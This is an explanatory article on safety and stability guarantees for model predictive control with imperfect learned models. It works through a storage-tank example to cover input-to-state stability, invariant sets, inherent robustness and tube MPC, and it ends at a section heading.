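# Safety guarantees from closed-loop replanning with imperfect learned models

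## What closed-loop replanning is and what counts as a guarantee

Closed-loop replanning controls a system using a model that need not be exact. The controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, measures the resulting state, and plans again from there. Its best-studied form is model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller makes each plan by solving an optimisation problem over a fixed number of future steps. Oil refineries and chemical plants have used MPC since the 1980s, and it has spread to power grids, vehicles and robots.

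Control engineers call the real system the plant, whether it is a reactor, a car or a warehouse. The model is a rule that predicts the plant's next state. A learned model is fitted to data and can be anything from a straight line to a large neural network. The model error is the difference between the predicted state and the state the plant reaches, and with a learned model it is almost never zero. Control theory contains proofs that the loop behaves well despite this error. "Behaves well" can mean that the state stays near its target, that the plant never exceeds its limits, or that the objective the controller minimizes comes close to its lowest possible value. These claims need different proofs, and one can hold where another fails.

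### One cycle of the loop

Suppose a controller uses a pump to keep the level of a storage tank at a set height. Let x be the level relative to that height, in decimetres, and let u be the change in level that the controller orders for the next period, at most 1 up or down. The model is x⁺ = x + u, where x⁺ is the next level. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017) work through this example in full in *Model Predictive Control*, the field's standard textbook. Kuntz and Rawlings (2024) add a model error to it in *Beyond inherent robustness*, so the plant follows x⁺ = x + (1 + θ)u, where θ is unknown to the controller. If the pump is worn and delivers 80 percent of what the controller orders, then θ = −0.2.

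The controller measures a level of 3. It uses the model to predict the next two levels for any pair of orders, and chooses the pair that minimizes half the sum of the squared levels and squared orders. The best pair is −1, −1, with predicted levels of 2 and 1. The controller sends only the first order to the pump, and the level falls to 2.2 instead of 2, a model error of 0.2. The controller then measures 2.2, drops the old plan and computes a new one, −1 followed by −0.6. Over the following periods the level falls to 1.4, 0.73, 0.38 and 0.20, and it continues towards zero although the model never improves.

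An agent that executed a whole plan without measuring the tank along the way would leave it at a different level. Using only the model's predictions, the same controller would order changes of −1, −1, −0.6, −0.24 and so on, which add up to −3 and bring the predicted level to its target. But the worn pump would lower the actual level by only 2.4, so the tank would stay 0.6 too high.

Outside disturbances widen the gap. Rawlings and colleagues take the same model without limits on the pump and add an unknown push of up to 1 in either direction at every step. They then compare the two extreme runs. After three steps, the runs are 6 apart under a fixed plan and 3.4 apart under a sequence of feedback rules, each of which computes the action from the current state. Over N steps, the spread under the fixed plan is 2N, while under feedback it levels off near 3.24 because each correction removes about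 60 percent of the deviation left by earlier pushes. Without uncertainty the two methods give identical results, so feedback helps only when the model or the surroundings are uncertain.

### The problem in symbols

At every step MPC solves the following problem:

> minimise ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + V_f(x(N))
>
> over the actions u(0), …, u(N−1), subject to
>
> x(0) = x, the state just measured,
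>
> x(k+1) = f̂(x(k), u(k)) for k = 0, …, N−1,
>
> (x(k), u(k)) ∈ Z for k = 0, …, N−1,
>
> x(N) ∈ X_f.

- f̂ is the model. The plant follows some other function f, and the model error at one step is w = f(x, u) − f̂(x, u).
- N is the horizon, the number of future steps that a plan covers. It is 2 for the tank.
- ℓ is the stage cost, the price of spending one step in state x with action u. For the tank it is ½(x² + u²).
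- Z contains the combinations of state and action that meet all constraints. The tank's pump limit is one such constraint, and a lowest permitted level would be another.
- V_f is the terminal cost, which stands in for everything that happens after the horizon.
- X_f is the terminal set, in which every plan must end. Kuntz and Rawlings use the levels between −1 and 1.

The first action of the best plan depends only on the measured state, so replanning defines a control law κ(x), and the closed loop is x⁺ = f(x, κ(x)). For the tank, κ(x) is −0.6x, limited to the range from −1 to 1. One can rarely write κ down like this. According to Rawlings and colleagues, the practical value of MPC is that it computes κ only at the plant's current state, which avoids the hopeless task of computing it for every state.

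Nominal MPC solves this problem as if f̂ were exact. Robust MPC changes the constraints so that the plan remains valid for every model error within a stated bound. It usually does this using a tube, a band around the planned path that is certain to contain the real path.

### Stability with and without model error

Place the target at x = 0 and write |x| for the distance from it. The loop is asymptotically stable if

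> |x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k),

where β increases with the starting distance and shrinks to zero as the number of steps k grows. A plant that starts near its target therefore stays near it, and in the long run it gets there.

Stability proofs use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that, like stored energy, is positive away from the target and decreases at each step. In MPC, the cost of the best available plan serves as this function. If the tank starts at level 3 and follows its model exactly, that cost falls from 8 to 3.25, then to 0.8 and 0.13.

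Optimising does not produce such a decrease by itself. For example, suppose the plant is x⁺ = 2x + u, with stage cost x² + u², a horizon of one step and no terminal cost. The objective does not penalise the next state, so the optimal action is u = 0, and the state doubles at every step even though the controller solves its problem perfectly. Adding a terminal cost fixes this if, everywhere in the terminal set, some permitted action keeps the state in the set and satisfies V_f(f̂(x, u)) ≤ V_f(x) − ℓ(x, u). This means that the terminal cost at x must be at least the stage cost of one more step plus the terminal cost at the predicted next state.

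All of this concerns a plant that matches the model. For a plant that does not, the usual property is input-to-state stability (ISS). Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on control with learned components, define it by the inequality

> |x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + γ(max |w(j)| over all j < k),

where w collects the model error and outside disturbances, and γ is zero for zero error and increases with it. The starting position fades with time. What remains is a distance that depends on the largest error so far. Near its target the tank obeys x⁺ = 0.4x + w, and if |w| never exceeds 0.1 the level ends up within 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, of the set height. A steady leak of 0.1 per period holds it at just that distance.

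The result was better with the worn pump, where the level went all the way to zero. The pump's error is proportional to the order and vanishes when the pump stands still, so the target remains a resting point of the real tank. Kuntz and Rawlings call convergence to the target despite the error strong stability, and reserve the term robust stability for ISS. A system whose controller has a valid proof of ISS may settle near the target and never reach it.

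### Limits, and states from which it is too late

Constraint satisfaction means that the plant itself, rather than the prediction, stays in Z at every step. Checking only the present state does not ensure this. For example, a car driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second, with a maximum braking deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, needs 25 metres to stop. At 15 metres from the wall it has not broken any limit yet, but no controller can prevent the collision.

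A state should therefore count as safe if the system can stay within its limits forever from there. Invariant sets make this precise. A set S is positive invariant (or forward invariant) for a loop x⁺ = f(x, κ(x)) if every state in S leads to a next state in S. It is control invariant if every state in S has a permitted action that keeps the next state in S. For the car with speed v, distance d and braking power a, the states with v² ≤ 2ad form a control invariant set because full braking never leads out of it. When the model has errors, the requirement must hold for every error that can occur, and a set that meets it is called robustly invariant. If the road is wet and the real braking power is 6, the car needs 33 metres to stop, so a set computed with a = 8 contains states from which it will hit the wall.

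Engineers can seldom compute the largest invariant set of a complicated plant, so MPC uses a small one as its terminal set. For a car approaching a wall, this could be the set of states in which the car is stopped in front of the wall. Every plan must then bring the car to a stop within N steps. The plan doesn't need to cover what happens after the horizon, because a stopped car can stay stopped.

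This implies recursive feasibility, the property that if a plan meeting all constraints exists now, one will exist at every later step. Suppose the current plan u(0), …, u(N−1) meets all constraints and ends in X_f. After the controller carries out u(0), the remaining actions u(1), …, u(N−1) are still available from the new state and still lead into X_f. Because X_f is control invariant, at least one permitted action keeps the state there. Appending that action gives a complete N-step plan, so the optimiser always has at least one feasible plan, though it may find a better one.

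The tutorial *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) points out that a smaller terminal set X_f shrinks the set of starting states that have a plan. With a two-step horizon and a terminal set from −1 to 1, the tank's controller can start from any level between −3 and 3. If the plan had to end exactly at zero, the range would be −2 to 2, and widening it would require a longer horizon.

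The argument also relies on the model at one step, where it assumes that the remaining actions start from the predicted state. If the plant is in a different state, the old plan may break a limit or miss X_f, and the new problem may have no solution. Rawlings and colleagues state that disturbances, model error or state estimation error may destroy recursive feasibility.

### Why the properties do not come as a package

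ISS reduces to ordinary stability when w = 0, but ordinary stability does not imply ISS, even for a plant that looks ordinary. Rawlings and colleagues show this with an example from Andrew Teel. The state has two components that follow x₁⁺ = x₁(1 − u) and x₂⁺ = |x|u, with u between −1 and 1, a horizon of two steps and the origin as terminal set. From any state with x₁ ≠ 0, the only plan is u = 1 followed by u = 0, and the loop reaches the origin in two steps. If a constant error δ keeps x₁ slightly above zero, the controller chooses u = 1 at every step and never applies the second step of the plan. x₂ then grows by at least δ at each step without bound, however small δ is. The cause is a jump in the control law at x₁ = 0.

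Neither form of stability guarantees that the level stays within its limits. If the tank's pump is 2.5 times as strong as the model assumes and the level starts at 1.6, the controller orders −0.96 and predicts 0.64, but the level drops to −0.8. The loop is still stable, since the level then goes to 0.4, −0.2 and so on towards zero. But if the pump runs dry below −0.5, it is damaged in the first period. Adding that limit to the optimisation problem would not have prevented this, because the predicted level was within the limit. Once the level was at −0.8, the problem would have had no solution.

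Conversely, a plant can respect every limit and have a plan at every step without settling. With a pump four times as strong as modelled, the level moves from 3 to −1, then to 1.4, then to −1.96, and from there alternates forever between 2.04 and −1.96. It always stays between −3 and 3, the range in which plans exist. Kuntz and Rawlings found that the level stays bounded but does not converge whenever the pump is more than 10/3 times as strong as modelled.

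Near-optimal cost is a separate guarantee from constraint satisfaction, since a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies all limits but doesn't do its job. A cost guarantee bounds how much higher the plant's closed-loop cost is than that of an ideal controller. The bound depends on whether that ideal is the best controller for the model or the best controller for the plant, which nobody can compute without knowing f. For quadratic costs and errors that stay proportional to the state and the action, *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) proves stability and, separately, a bound on the closed-loop cost relative to the model's optimal cost. The bounds involve a trade-off between horizon length, mismatch size and discounting (giving later costs less weight).

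### Three strengths of guarantee

Claims about limits also vary in strictness. Under a worst-case guarantee, the plant never leaves Z, whatever values the error w(k) takes in a stated set W. The error must be bounded, because if it can be arbitrarily large, even with a tiny probability, no controller can in general keep the plant within its limits with certainty.

A probabilistic guarantee then replaces it, for example that the plant stays within its limits with a probability of at least 99 percent. If the 99 percent applies to each step separately and violations occur independently, the chance of 100 steps without a violation is only 37 percent. A 99 percent guarantee for the whole run is far stronger, and the two are easy to confuse in a summary.

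The weakest form limits violation on average. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from trial and reward, researchers often require the expected sum of violation costs to stay within a budget d. A budget averaging one minute of overheating per day allows a hundred minutes on one day in a hundred if the other days have none. Schoellig and colleagues describe this as trading strict invariance for guarantees about the long-run average. Soft constraints are a related device that involves no probabilities. They let the optimiser exceed a limit but incur a penalty, so the problem still has a solution when hard limits would leave none. Finding a plan is then no longer evidence that the plan is safe.

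Each guarantee, strong or weak, is conditional on its assumptions. The standard stability proof for nominal MPC assumes that the controller has the exact state, that the optimiser finds the true minimum every time and that the next state matches the prediction. Robustness results relax the last assumption, but a typical theorem proves only that some tolerable error size δ > 0 exists, without giving its value. An engineer whose learned model is off by 5 percent therefore cannot tell from the theorem whether that error is small enough.

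Robust MPC uses a stated bound on the uncertainty, and its guarantee depends on that bound. Rawlings and colleagues caution in their chapter on robust MPC that the controllers are robust only to the uncertainties the designer has specified and may fail when a disturbance exceeds its assumed size. With a learned model, the bound comes from data and depends on the assumptions of the statistical method used to derive it. Schoellig and colleagues note, for example, that Bayesian linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of preselected functions and estimates the uncertainty of the fit, becomes overconfident if those functions are wrong. The plant could then violate its limits even though the controller's proof is still valid.

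## What feedback alone does to model error

Nominal MPC plans as if its model were exact, so only the next measurement corrects the model's mistakes. How well this works depends on how fast errors grow between measurements and on whether the controller's response shrinks deviations on the real plant.

### How errors grow along a plan

Suppose that the model's prediction of the next state is never wrong by more than w̄. Start the plant and the model from the same measured state and give both the same actions. After one step they are at most w̄ apart. At the second step the model makes a new error of up to w̄, and it also starts from a state that is already wrong. The effect of the wrong starting state depends on the model's Lipschitz constant L, the smallest number for which

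> |f̂(x, u) − f̂(y, u)| ≤ L|x − y|

for all states x and y and every action u. L is the largest factor by which one step of the model can magnify the distance between two states. If e(k) is the gap between plant and prediction after k steps, then

> e(k+1) ≤ L e(k) + w̄, and therefore e(k) ≤ w̄(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

For L below 1, the gap never exceeds w̄/(1 − L). For L = 1 it can grow in proportion to the number of steps, and for L above 1 it can grow exponentially. With L = 2, a one-step error of 0.01 can become 10.23 after ten steps. The gap can also grow large when L is only slightly above 1. The pendulum that the controller has to balance upright in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* has L ≈ 1.076 for 0.1-second steps. Over 45 steps, or 4.5 seconds, the gap can reach about 340 times the one-step error. This is a worst case, since errors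 can partly cancel and L describes the most sensitive state and direction.

Each measurement resets the gap between the predicted and actual state to zero, so a controller that replans at every step never executes the later part of a plan, where most of the error has accumulated. In the plant x⁺ = 2x + u + w, with |w| at most 0.01, carrying out ten planned actions without measuring can leave the state 10.23 away from its predicted position. If the controller instead measures x at every step and applies u = −1.5x, the loop becomes x⁺ = 0.5x + w, and the state settles within 0.02 of the target. The model error is the same in both cases, but each step doubles the effect of earlier errors without measurements and halves it with feedback.

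The later part of a plan still matters because the controller chooses its first action by adding up costs over the whole horizon, including states that it predicts badly. Earlier robustness bounds therefore generally allowed less model error as the horizon grew, and they failed for an infinite horizon. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* removes this dependence on horizon length. The proof splits the predicted cost at an intermediate step and applies the error-growth bound up to that step. By then, a good plan has brought the state close to the target, so little cost remains for later errors to affect.

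The errors that such a theorem allows can still be tiny. In the pendulum example, the plant is the exact motion and the model is a standard numerical approximation of it. They differ by at most 1.5 millionths of the combined size of state and action, and the theorem guarantees stability for this mismatch at every horizon of 45 steps or more. With the example's constants, the largest mismatch the theorem tolerates is roughly ten millionths. A fitted model that is off by one percent has about a thousand times that error. The theorem would not show that its loop is stable, though it might well be, since the paper describes the bounds as possibly "fairly conservative".

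### A pump with the wrong strength

The storage tank is simple enough to calculate the true tolerance. Its plant is x⁺ = x + (1 + θ)u, and the model assumes θ = 0. Over two steps the controller minimises

> ½[x² + (x + u₀)² + (x + u₀ + u₁)² + u₀² + u₁²].

Setting the derivatives with respect to u₀ and u₁ to zero gives 3u₀ + u₁ = −2x and u₀ + 2u₁ = −x, so u₀ = −0.6x and u₁ = −0.2x. Rawlings's lecture slides *Nonlinear model predictive control* (2022) show that the pump limit only clips the first action, u₀, to between −1 and 1. Kuntz and Rawlings write the resulting control law as u = −sat(3x/5).

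Near the target the pump limit plays no role, and the real tank follows

> x⁺ = x − 0.6(1 + θ)x = (1 − 0.6(1 + θ))x.

The level converges if the factor in front of x lies between −1 and 1, which means −1 < θ < 7/3.

| Real pump strength, 1 + θ | Factor per step | Level near the target |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.3 | moves away |
| 0 | 1 | does not change |
| 0.8 | 0.52 | converges from one side |
| 5/3 | 0 | reaches the target in one step |
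| 2 | −0.2 | converges, alternating between sides |
| 3 | −0.8 | converges slowly, alternating between sides |
| 4 | −1.4 | alternates without converging |

The loop tolerates very large errors in one direction. A pump three times as strong as modelled (θ = 2) still brings the level to its target, and one 5/3 times as strong gets there faster than a pump that matches the model. In the other direction, the loop fails as soon as the model has the sign of the action wrong. With θ = −1.5, an order to lower the level raises it by half the ordered amount. The controller then measures a higher level and orders a larger reduction, which raises the level further. This error is smaller in magnitude than θ = 2, so an average prediction error would not distinguish the two cases properly. Whether the loop converges depends on how the error affects the controller's response.

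When θ is above 7/3, the pump limit keeps the swings bounded, but they can still leave the range from −3 to 3 in which plans exist. If the pump is five times as strong as modelled, a level of 5/3 drops in one step to −3.33, where the controller has no valid plan.

Suppose the level must never fall below its set height, so that x ≥ 0 is a constraint. Let θ = 1 and x = 1. The controller orders −0.6 and the model predicts 0.4, but the plant reaches −0.2. The loop is stable but violates the constraint, as with the pump that ran dry.

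Once again, including the constraint in the optimisation makes no difference, because the predicted levels already meet it. The real level stays on the permitted side only if the factor 1 − 0.6(1 + θ) is not negative, which requires θ ≤ 2/3. For every θ between 2/3 and 7/3, the loop is stable but violates the constraint. Planning against a stricter limit than the real one (constraint tightening) can prevent this, but the controller then needs a bound on θ.

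### Why nominal MPC usually tolerates some error

For most plants, nobody can calculate the tolerance as directly as for the tank. Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, prove that it is greater than zero under fairly general conditions. They call this inherent robustness because the controller has it without being designed for disturbances. In their setting, the plant follows x⁺ = f̂(x, u) + d, where the process disturbance d can include the model error, and the controller measures x + e instead of x.

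- The model, the stage cost and the terminal cost are continuous. The target is a resting point of the model and costs nothing.
- The permitted actions form a closed and bounded set that contains the resting action. There are no hard limits on the states.
- The terminal set contains all states with V_f(x) ≤ τ, for some τ > 0. In this set a known terminal control law lowers the terminal cost by at least the stage cost at every step.
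- The stage cost has a lower bound that rises without limit as the state moves away from the target or the action grows.

The optimiser does not have to find the best plan. At each step the controller builds a plan, called a warm start, from the unused actions of the previous plan and one further action from the terminal control law. It may then use any valid plan that costs no more than the warm start. Close to the target, the plan's cost must also not exceed the terminal cost of the present state. If the solver runs out of time, the controller can carry out the warm start. Being able to use a suboptimal plan matters for nonlinear models, where optimisers often cannot guarantee that they have found the true minimum.

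The usual proof of recursive feasibility fails under model error because the unused actions no longer start from the predicted state. Allan and colleagues overcome this with the slack that the terminal control law creates. In the tank example, the terminal set runs from −1 to 1 and the terminal action is −x/2. The previous plan ended in that set, and the extra action halves the plan's final level, so without error the warm start ends between −0.5 and 0.5. An unexpected push w at the first step shifts the whole predicted path by w. If |w| is at most 0.5, the warm start still ends in the terminal set, and the controller has a valid plan.

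It remains to show that the cost of the plans does not creep upwards. Consider all pairs of a state and a valid plan whose cost is at most ρ. If the cost is in the upper half of this range, the loop is some distance from the target, so the next step lowers the cost by at least a fixed amount. A small enough disturbance cannot cancel that reduction. If the cost is in the lower half, the disturbance may raise it, but a small one cannot raise it past ρ. The loop therefore never leaves this set. Within it, the cost V satisfies

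> V(next) ≤ V(now) − α(distance from the target) + σ(|w|),

where w now collects the process disturbance and the measurement errors, and α and σ are increasing functions that start at zero. Such an inequality implies ISS. Far from the target the reduction outweighs the disturbance, and close to it the two can balance.

The theorem states that for every ρ > 0 there is some δ > 0 such that the loop is ISS on this set if all disturbances stay below δ. It gives no number for δ, which the proof defines as the smallest of three thresholds. These depend on functions that must exist because the model and the costs are continuous. For a particular plant, one could try to calculate the thresholds, as with the 0.5 for the tank's warm start. But if the model doubled deviations at every step and the horizon were ten steps, the same slack of 0.5 at the end of the plan would allow an initial error of only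 0.5/1024, or about 0.0005. Allan and colleagues also point out that δ may shrink as ρ grows, so a guarantee for a larger set of starting states may tolerate only smaller errors.

The bound must hold at every state and action the loop visits, so a learned model with a small average error may still violate it if the error is large in one region. If the controller refits its model during operation, the updates can also disturb the loop. *Certainty-equivalent adaptive MPC for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2026) proves a similar inequality for this case, which bounds the increase in cost in terms of the disturbances, the one-step prediction error and the change in parameter estimates between steps. The result allows discontinuous control laws. *Characterizing Robustness in Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2026) derives a stability criterion for infinite-horizon controllers designed on a data-driven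 model and interprets it as an "uncertainty budget", the amount of model error the loop can tolerate before stability is in doubt.

The theorem of Allan and colleagues doesn't cover hard state constraints. The terminal control law creates slack by pulling the end of the plan inwards, but nothing similar happens along the rest of the path. The optimal route around an obstacle often passes right beside it, so if a disturbance shifts the starting point slightly, the same actions may lead into the obstacle. Allan and colleagues therefore use soft constraints for the states. Kuntz and Rawlings also leave state constraints out, arguing that nominal MPC cannot guarantee that a plan meeting them will continue to exist. Limits on the actions are easier to guarantee because the controller chooses the actions.

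### When the plant returns exactly to its target

The tank with the worn pump showed strong stability, and Kuntz and Rawlings prove that nominal MPC achieves it for a wider class of plants. Their main theorem requires quadratic stage and terminal costs, the usual conditions on the terminal set, and a smooth plant. The target must also remain a resting point of the plant for every value of the unknown parameter θ (f(0, 0, θ) = 0). Then for every ρ > 0 there is some δ > 0 such that the distance from the target shrinks exponentially for all |θ| ≤ δ, even if θ changes over time.

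If the target is a resting point of both the model and the plant, and both are smooth, the model error near the target is at most proportional to the size of the state and the action. This error then raises the cost by at most σ(|θ|)|x|², while each step of the nominal loop lowers it by at least c|x|². If θ is small enough that σ(|θ|) < c, the reduction is larger than the increase at every distance from the target. With a steady leak, the error would stay the same as |x| goes to zero, so below some distance the increase would exceed the reduction.

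The condition holds in path planning and inventory problems, where doing nothing leaves the state unchanged. In many other plants, the resting action depends on θ. For example, a heater weaker than its model needs a higher setting to hold the same temperature. The controller must then estimate the right resting state and action while it runs. According to Kuntz and Rawlings, convergence to the target then also requires the resting point to depend continuously on the parameters, the parameters to eventually stop changing, and the estimation errors to vanish.

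A fixed resting point is not sufficient without smoothness or some other condition on how fast the error vanishes. In one of Kuntz and Rawlings's counterexamples, the plant's next state has the same sign as x + (1 + θ)u and magnitude √|x + (1 + θ)u|. The nominal controller uses u = −x for states between −1 and 1, so the next state has magnitude √(|θ||x|). If θ = 0.25, a state that starts 0.01 from the target moves to a distance of 0.05, then 0.11, then 0.17, and eventually approaches 0.25. The target is still a resting point, but the square root is infinitely steep there and magnifies small errors. The loop is ISS but not strongly stable. Smoothness is not necessary, however, since Kuntz and Rawlings give another example in which the plant is not differentiable at the target and still returns to it.

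### Loops with no tolerance at all

Some closed loops are stable when the model is exact but tolerate no model error. *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (Grimm, Messina and colleagues, 2003) gives examples with state constraints and others that combine a terminal constraint with a short horizon. Teel's *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control* describes how arbitrarily small disturbances can keep the state a fixed distance from the point the controller was supposed to stabilise, so reducing the model error does not help as long as some error remains.

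Teel's two-component system, in which an error of any size δ drives x₂ up without bound, shows how this happens. On the line x₁ = 0, the state can reach the origin in one step. Just beside the line, however small x₁ is, it needs two steps, so the best plan costs one stage more. At each step, the controller predicts that the state will land on the line, where the remaining cost is low. The error puts the state slightly beside the line, where the cost is higher by an amount that does not shrink with δ. This increase cancels the progress the step should have made, and the same happens at the next step.

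If the optimal cost is continuous, a small enough error changes it by less than the controller reduces it at each step. Grimm, Tuna and colleagues (2004), in *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust*, proved that a continuous optimal cost is sufficient for inherent robustness and gave examples of loops that lack this robustness. Allan and colleagues report that the paper also established robustness for linear models with quadratic costs and linear constraints. The lack of robustness is therefore a concern for nonlinear problems, or at least problems with more complicated constraints.

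The optimal cost can stay continuous where the control law jumps. A robot in front of an obstacle may switch abruptly from going left to going right, but both routes have the same cost at the point where it switches. Rawlings constructs a smooth objective with two valleys that shows this behavior. To make the optimal cost jump as well, he has to let the set of permitted actions change abruptly. In his example, a band of permitted actions around zero narrows as x rises to 0 and disappears once x is positive, leaving only actions between 1 and 3. State constraints, and short horizons with terminal constraints, cause trouble in the examples of Grimm and colleagues because they allow a small shift in the state to remove the only low-cost plan.

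Later work has found loops that are robust even though the optimal cost jumps. Allan and colleagues give one with the plant

> x⁺ = x(5u + 1/(1 + (x − 1)²)), with u between 0 and 1.

The horizon is two steps and the terminal set runs from −0.5 to 0.5. If the state starts between about 0.66 and 3.05 and the controller does nothing, the state cannot reach the terminal set within two steps. The controller must first push it away from the set, to at least 3.41, from where it falls to 0.5 or less in a single step. The best action and the optimal cost both jump at about 0.66 and 3.05. The theorem still applies because its proof needs a valid warm start and does not need the optimal cost to be continuous. Teel's system does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions because its terminal set is a single point, where an extra terminal action cannot create slack.

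A harder case is the system x₁⁺ = x₁ + u, x₂⁺ = x₂ + u³, which researchers have used since 1995 to show that MPC can produce discontinuous control laws. No continuous law can stabilise it. As Rawlings explains, u must be negative where both components are positive and positive where both are negative, so a continuous law would have to pass through zero somewhere in between, and the state would stay there. With a horizon of three steps and the origin as the terminal set, the optimal cost jumps along the curve x₂ = x₁³/9, at points arbitrarily close to the origin. On the curve, the best plan is three equal moves of −x₁/3. When the state crosses to one side of the curve, neither this plan nor any plan near it is feasible.

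Allan and Rawlings (2018) prove in *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC* that this loop nevertheless tolerates small errors. After one step of the nominal loop, the remaining two actions are enough to reach the origin, so the predicted state lies in the set of states from which two actions suffice. That set touches the curve of jumps only at the origin, and the gap between them widens with distance from the origin. Far from the origin, a small disturbance therefore cannot carry the state across the curve. Close to the origin it can, but the optimal cost there is small on both sides of the curve, so the jump does little harm.

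Their theorem covers any system in which one step leads into an invariant set with such a widening gap. This leaves fewer cases in which a discontinuity is dangerous, but it does not refute the earlier examples. The (u, u³) system has no state constraints, and Allan and Rawlings note that their condition is difficult to verify for other systems. Teel proposes reformulating some state-constrained problems to guarantee robust stability. An engineer with a nonlinear learned model and hard state limits therefore cannot assume that the tolerance is positive.

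### What trusting an estimated model costs

Stability leaves open how much worse the loop performs than one with a perfect model. For linear systems, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, give a precise answer. Certainty equivalence means fitting a model to data and designing the controller as if the fitted model were true. In their main setting the plant is

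> x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w,

where A and B are unknown matrices and w is random noise from a normal distribution, independent from step to step. The objective is the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, with known matrices Q and R. There are no constraints on states or actions. For this problem the best controller is a fixed linear rule u = Kx, which plays the role of MPC with an infinite horizon.

Let ε bound the errors in the estimates of A and B, and let J be the average cost. Mania and colleagues prove that

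> J(controller from the estimated model) − J(best controller for the plant) ≤ Cε²,

provided that ε is small enough. The square comes from the shape of the cost near its minimum. An error of ε in the model changes the feedback matrix K by an amount proportional to ε. The cost is flat to first order at the best K, so a small change in K raises the cost only in proportion to the square of that change.

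The tank illustrates this if one removes the pump limit, adds random disturbances and gives the controller an infinite horizon. The best rule for the model is then u = −0.618x. If the real pump is 10 percent stronger than modelled, this rule's cost is 0.15 percent higher than that of the best rule for the real pump. Doubling the error to 20 percent raises the extra cost about fourfold, to 0.61 percent. Larger errors do not follow this pattern. The extra cost is 21 percent if the pump is twice as strong as modelled, and the cost more than quadruples if it is three times as strong. Near 3.24 times the modelled strength, the loop becomes unstable and the cost becomes infinite.

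The theorem requires Q and R to be positive definite, so that the objective penalises every deviation and every action. It also requires the plant to be controllable, meaning that suitable actions can move it from any state to any other. An alternative version of the bound requires only that some linear feedback stabilises the plant. Mania and colleagues extend the quadratic rate to systems in which the controller receives only noisy measurements of part of the state.

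The constant C depends on the plant, and no single threshold for ε works for all plants. The paper gives the example of a plant x⁺ = x + εu with the estimate x⁺ = x. The estimation error is only ε, but the action has no effect in the estimated model, so no controller can stabilise that model. An estimate with the wrong sign would be worse. If the action has a weak effect, a small error is enough to reverse the estimated sign, and the loop would then diverge, as the tank did for θ below −1.

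The explicit bounds also require a much smaller model error than the loop can actually tolerate. For the tank, the paper's general formula guarantees the quadratic rate only if the error is below about 0.0009, but the actual loop has an extra cost of less than one percent at an error of 0.2. Mania and colleagues chose a simple expression over a tight one, so their result is useful mainly for the rate.

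Estimation errors typically fall with the square root of the number of samples, so a hundred times as much data reduces ε by a factor of ten and, at that rate, the extra cost by a factor of about a hundred. Dean and colleagues had earlier designed a robust controller for the same problem that allows for errors in A and B. Its proven extra cost is proportional to ε, so the same increase in data reduces it only tenfold, but its guarantee holds for larger errors. Allowing for error can prevent instability when the model is rough, but makes performance worse when the model is good. Experiments by Dean and colleagues showed the same pattern.

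The difference also appears when a controller learns while it operates, adding random variations to its actions to gather information and refitting its model from time to time. If it uses certainty equivalence and gradually shrinks the variations, the total extra cost over T steps grows roughly as √T, so the average extra cost per step goes to zero. The proven rate for Dean and colleagues' approach is T^(2/3).

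These results concern cost alone. The random disturbances in this setting are unbounded, which rules out a worst-case guarantee for limits on the state.

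## Keeping constraints when the model error is bounded

Nominal MPC can break a limit because it checks only the predicted state. Robust MPC checks every state the plant could reach, which requires a set W that contains every possible model error. Engineers usually estimate W from data, and can then build a controller that keeps the plant within its limits for every sequence of errors from W. The most common practical method is tube MPC, which takes little more computing than nominal MPC but restricts the plan to only part of the permitted range of states and actions.

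### Building the tube

Suppose the plant follows x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, where the matrices A and B are known and the error w always lies in a set W. The state must stay in a set X and the action in a set U. Richards (2023) builds the controller for this case step by step in *Robust and adaptive MPC*.

In the storage tank example, let x now be the height above the lowest permitted level, so the constraint is x ≥ 0. The plant is x⁺ = x + u + w with |u| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ 0.2. A leak of up to 0.2 per period satisfies the bound on w. So does a pump whose strength is within 20 percent of the modelled value, because no order exceeds 1.

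The controller splits the real state x into a planned state z and a deviation e = x − z. The planned state follows the model exactly, z⁺ = Az + Bv, where v is the planned action. Subtracting this from the plant's equation leaves

> e⁺ = Ae + B(u − v) + w.

If the controller carried out the planned action unchanged, B(u − v) would be zero and nothing would counteract the deviation. It therefore adds a correction and orders u = v − Ke, where K is a matrix that engineers fix in advance. The deviation then follows

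> e⁺ = (A − BK)e + w.

The gain K is chosen so that A − BK makes deviations shrink toward zero. In the tank, K = 0.5 gives e⁺ = 0.5e + w, so each step halves the old deviation and adds a new error.

The deviation then always stays in a bounded set E. One finds E by starting from zero deviation and repeating E(k+1) = (A − BK)E(k) ⊕ W, where ⊕ forms all sums of one element from each set. In the tank, the largest possible deviation is 0.2 after one step, then 0.3, then 0.35, and it approaches 0.4. A deviation of 0.4 halves to 0.2, and a new error can bring it back to 0.4 at most, so the interval from −0.4 to 0.4 is robustly invariant. Placing this interval around each planned state gives the tube that contains the real path.

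The next step is constraint tightening. A planned state z is acceptable if z + e lies in X for every e in E, and a planned action v is acceptable if v − Ke lies in U for every e in E. For the tank, x ≥ 0 becomes z ≥ 0.4. Corrections can use up to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the pump's range, so the planned action must satisfy |v| ≤ 0.8. If the limits are linear, each moves inwards by a fixed distance that engineers compute once, before operation, and the number of limits the optimiser checks stays the same.

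The plan must also end in a terminal set X_f that meets the tightened limits. From any state in X_f, a terminal controller can keep the planned state in the set while satisfying the tightened action limit. The tank's terminal set could contain the levels from 0.4 to 1, with a terminal controller that leaves the pump at rest.

At each step, the controller measures x and optimises the planned actions together with the planned starting state z(0), which can differ from x as long as x − z(0) lies in E. This freedom makes the proof of recursive feasibility short.

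### Why a feasible plan always remains

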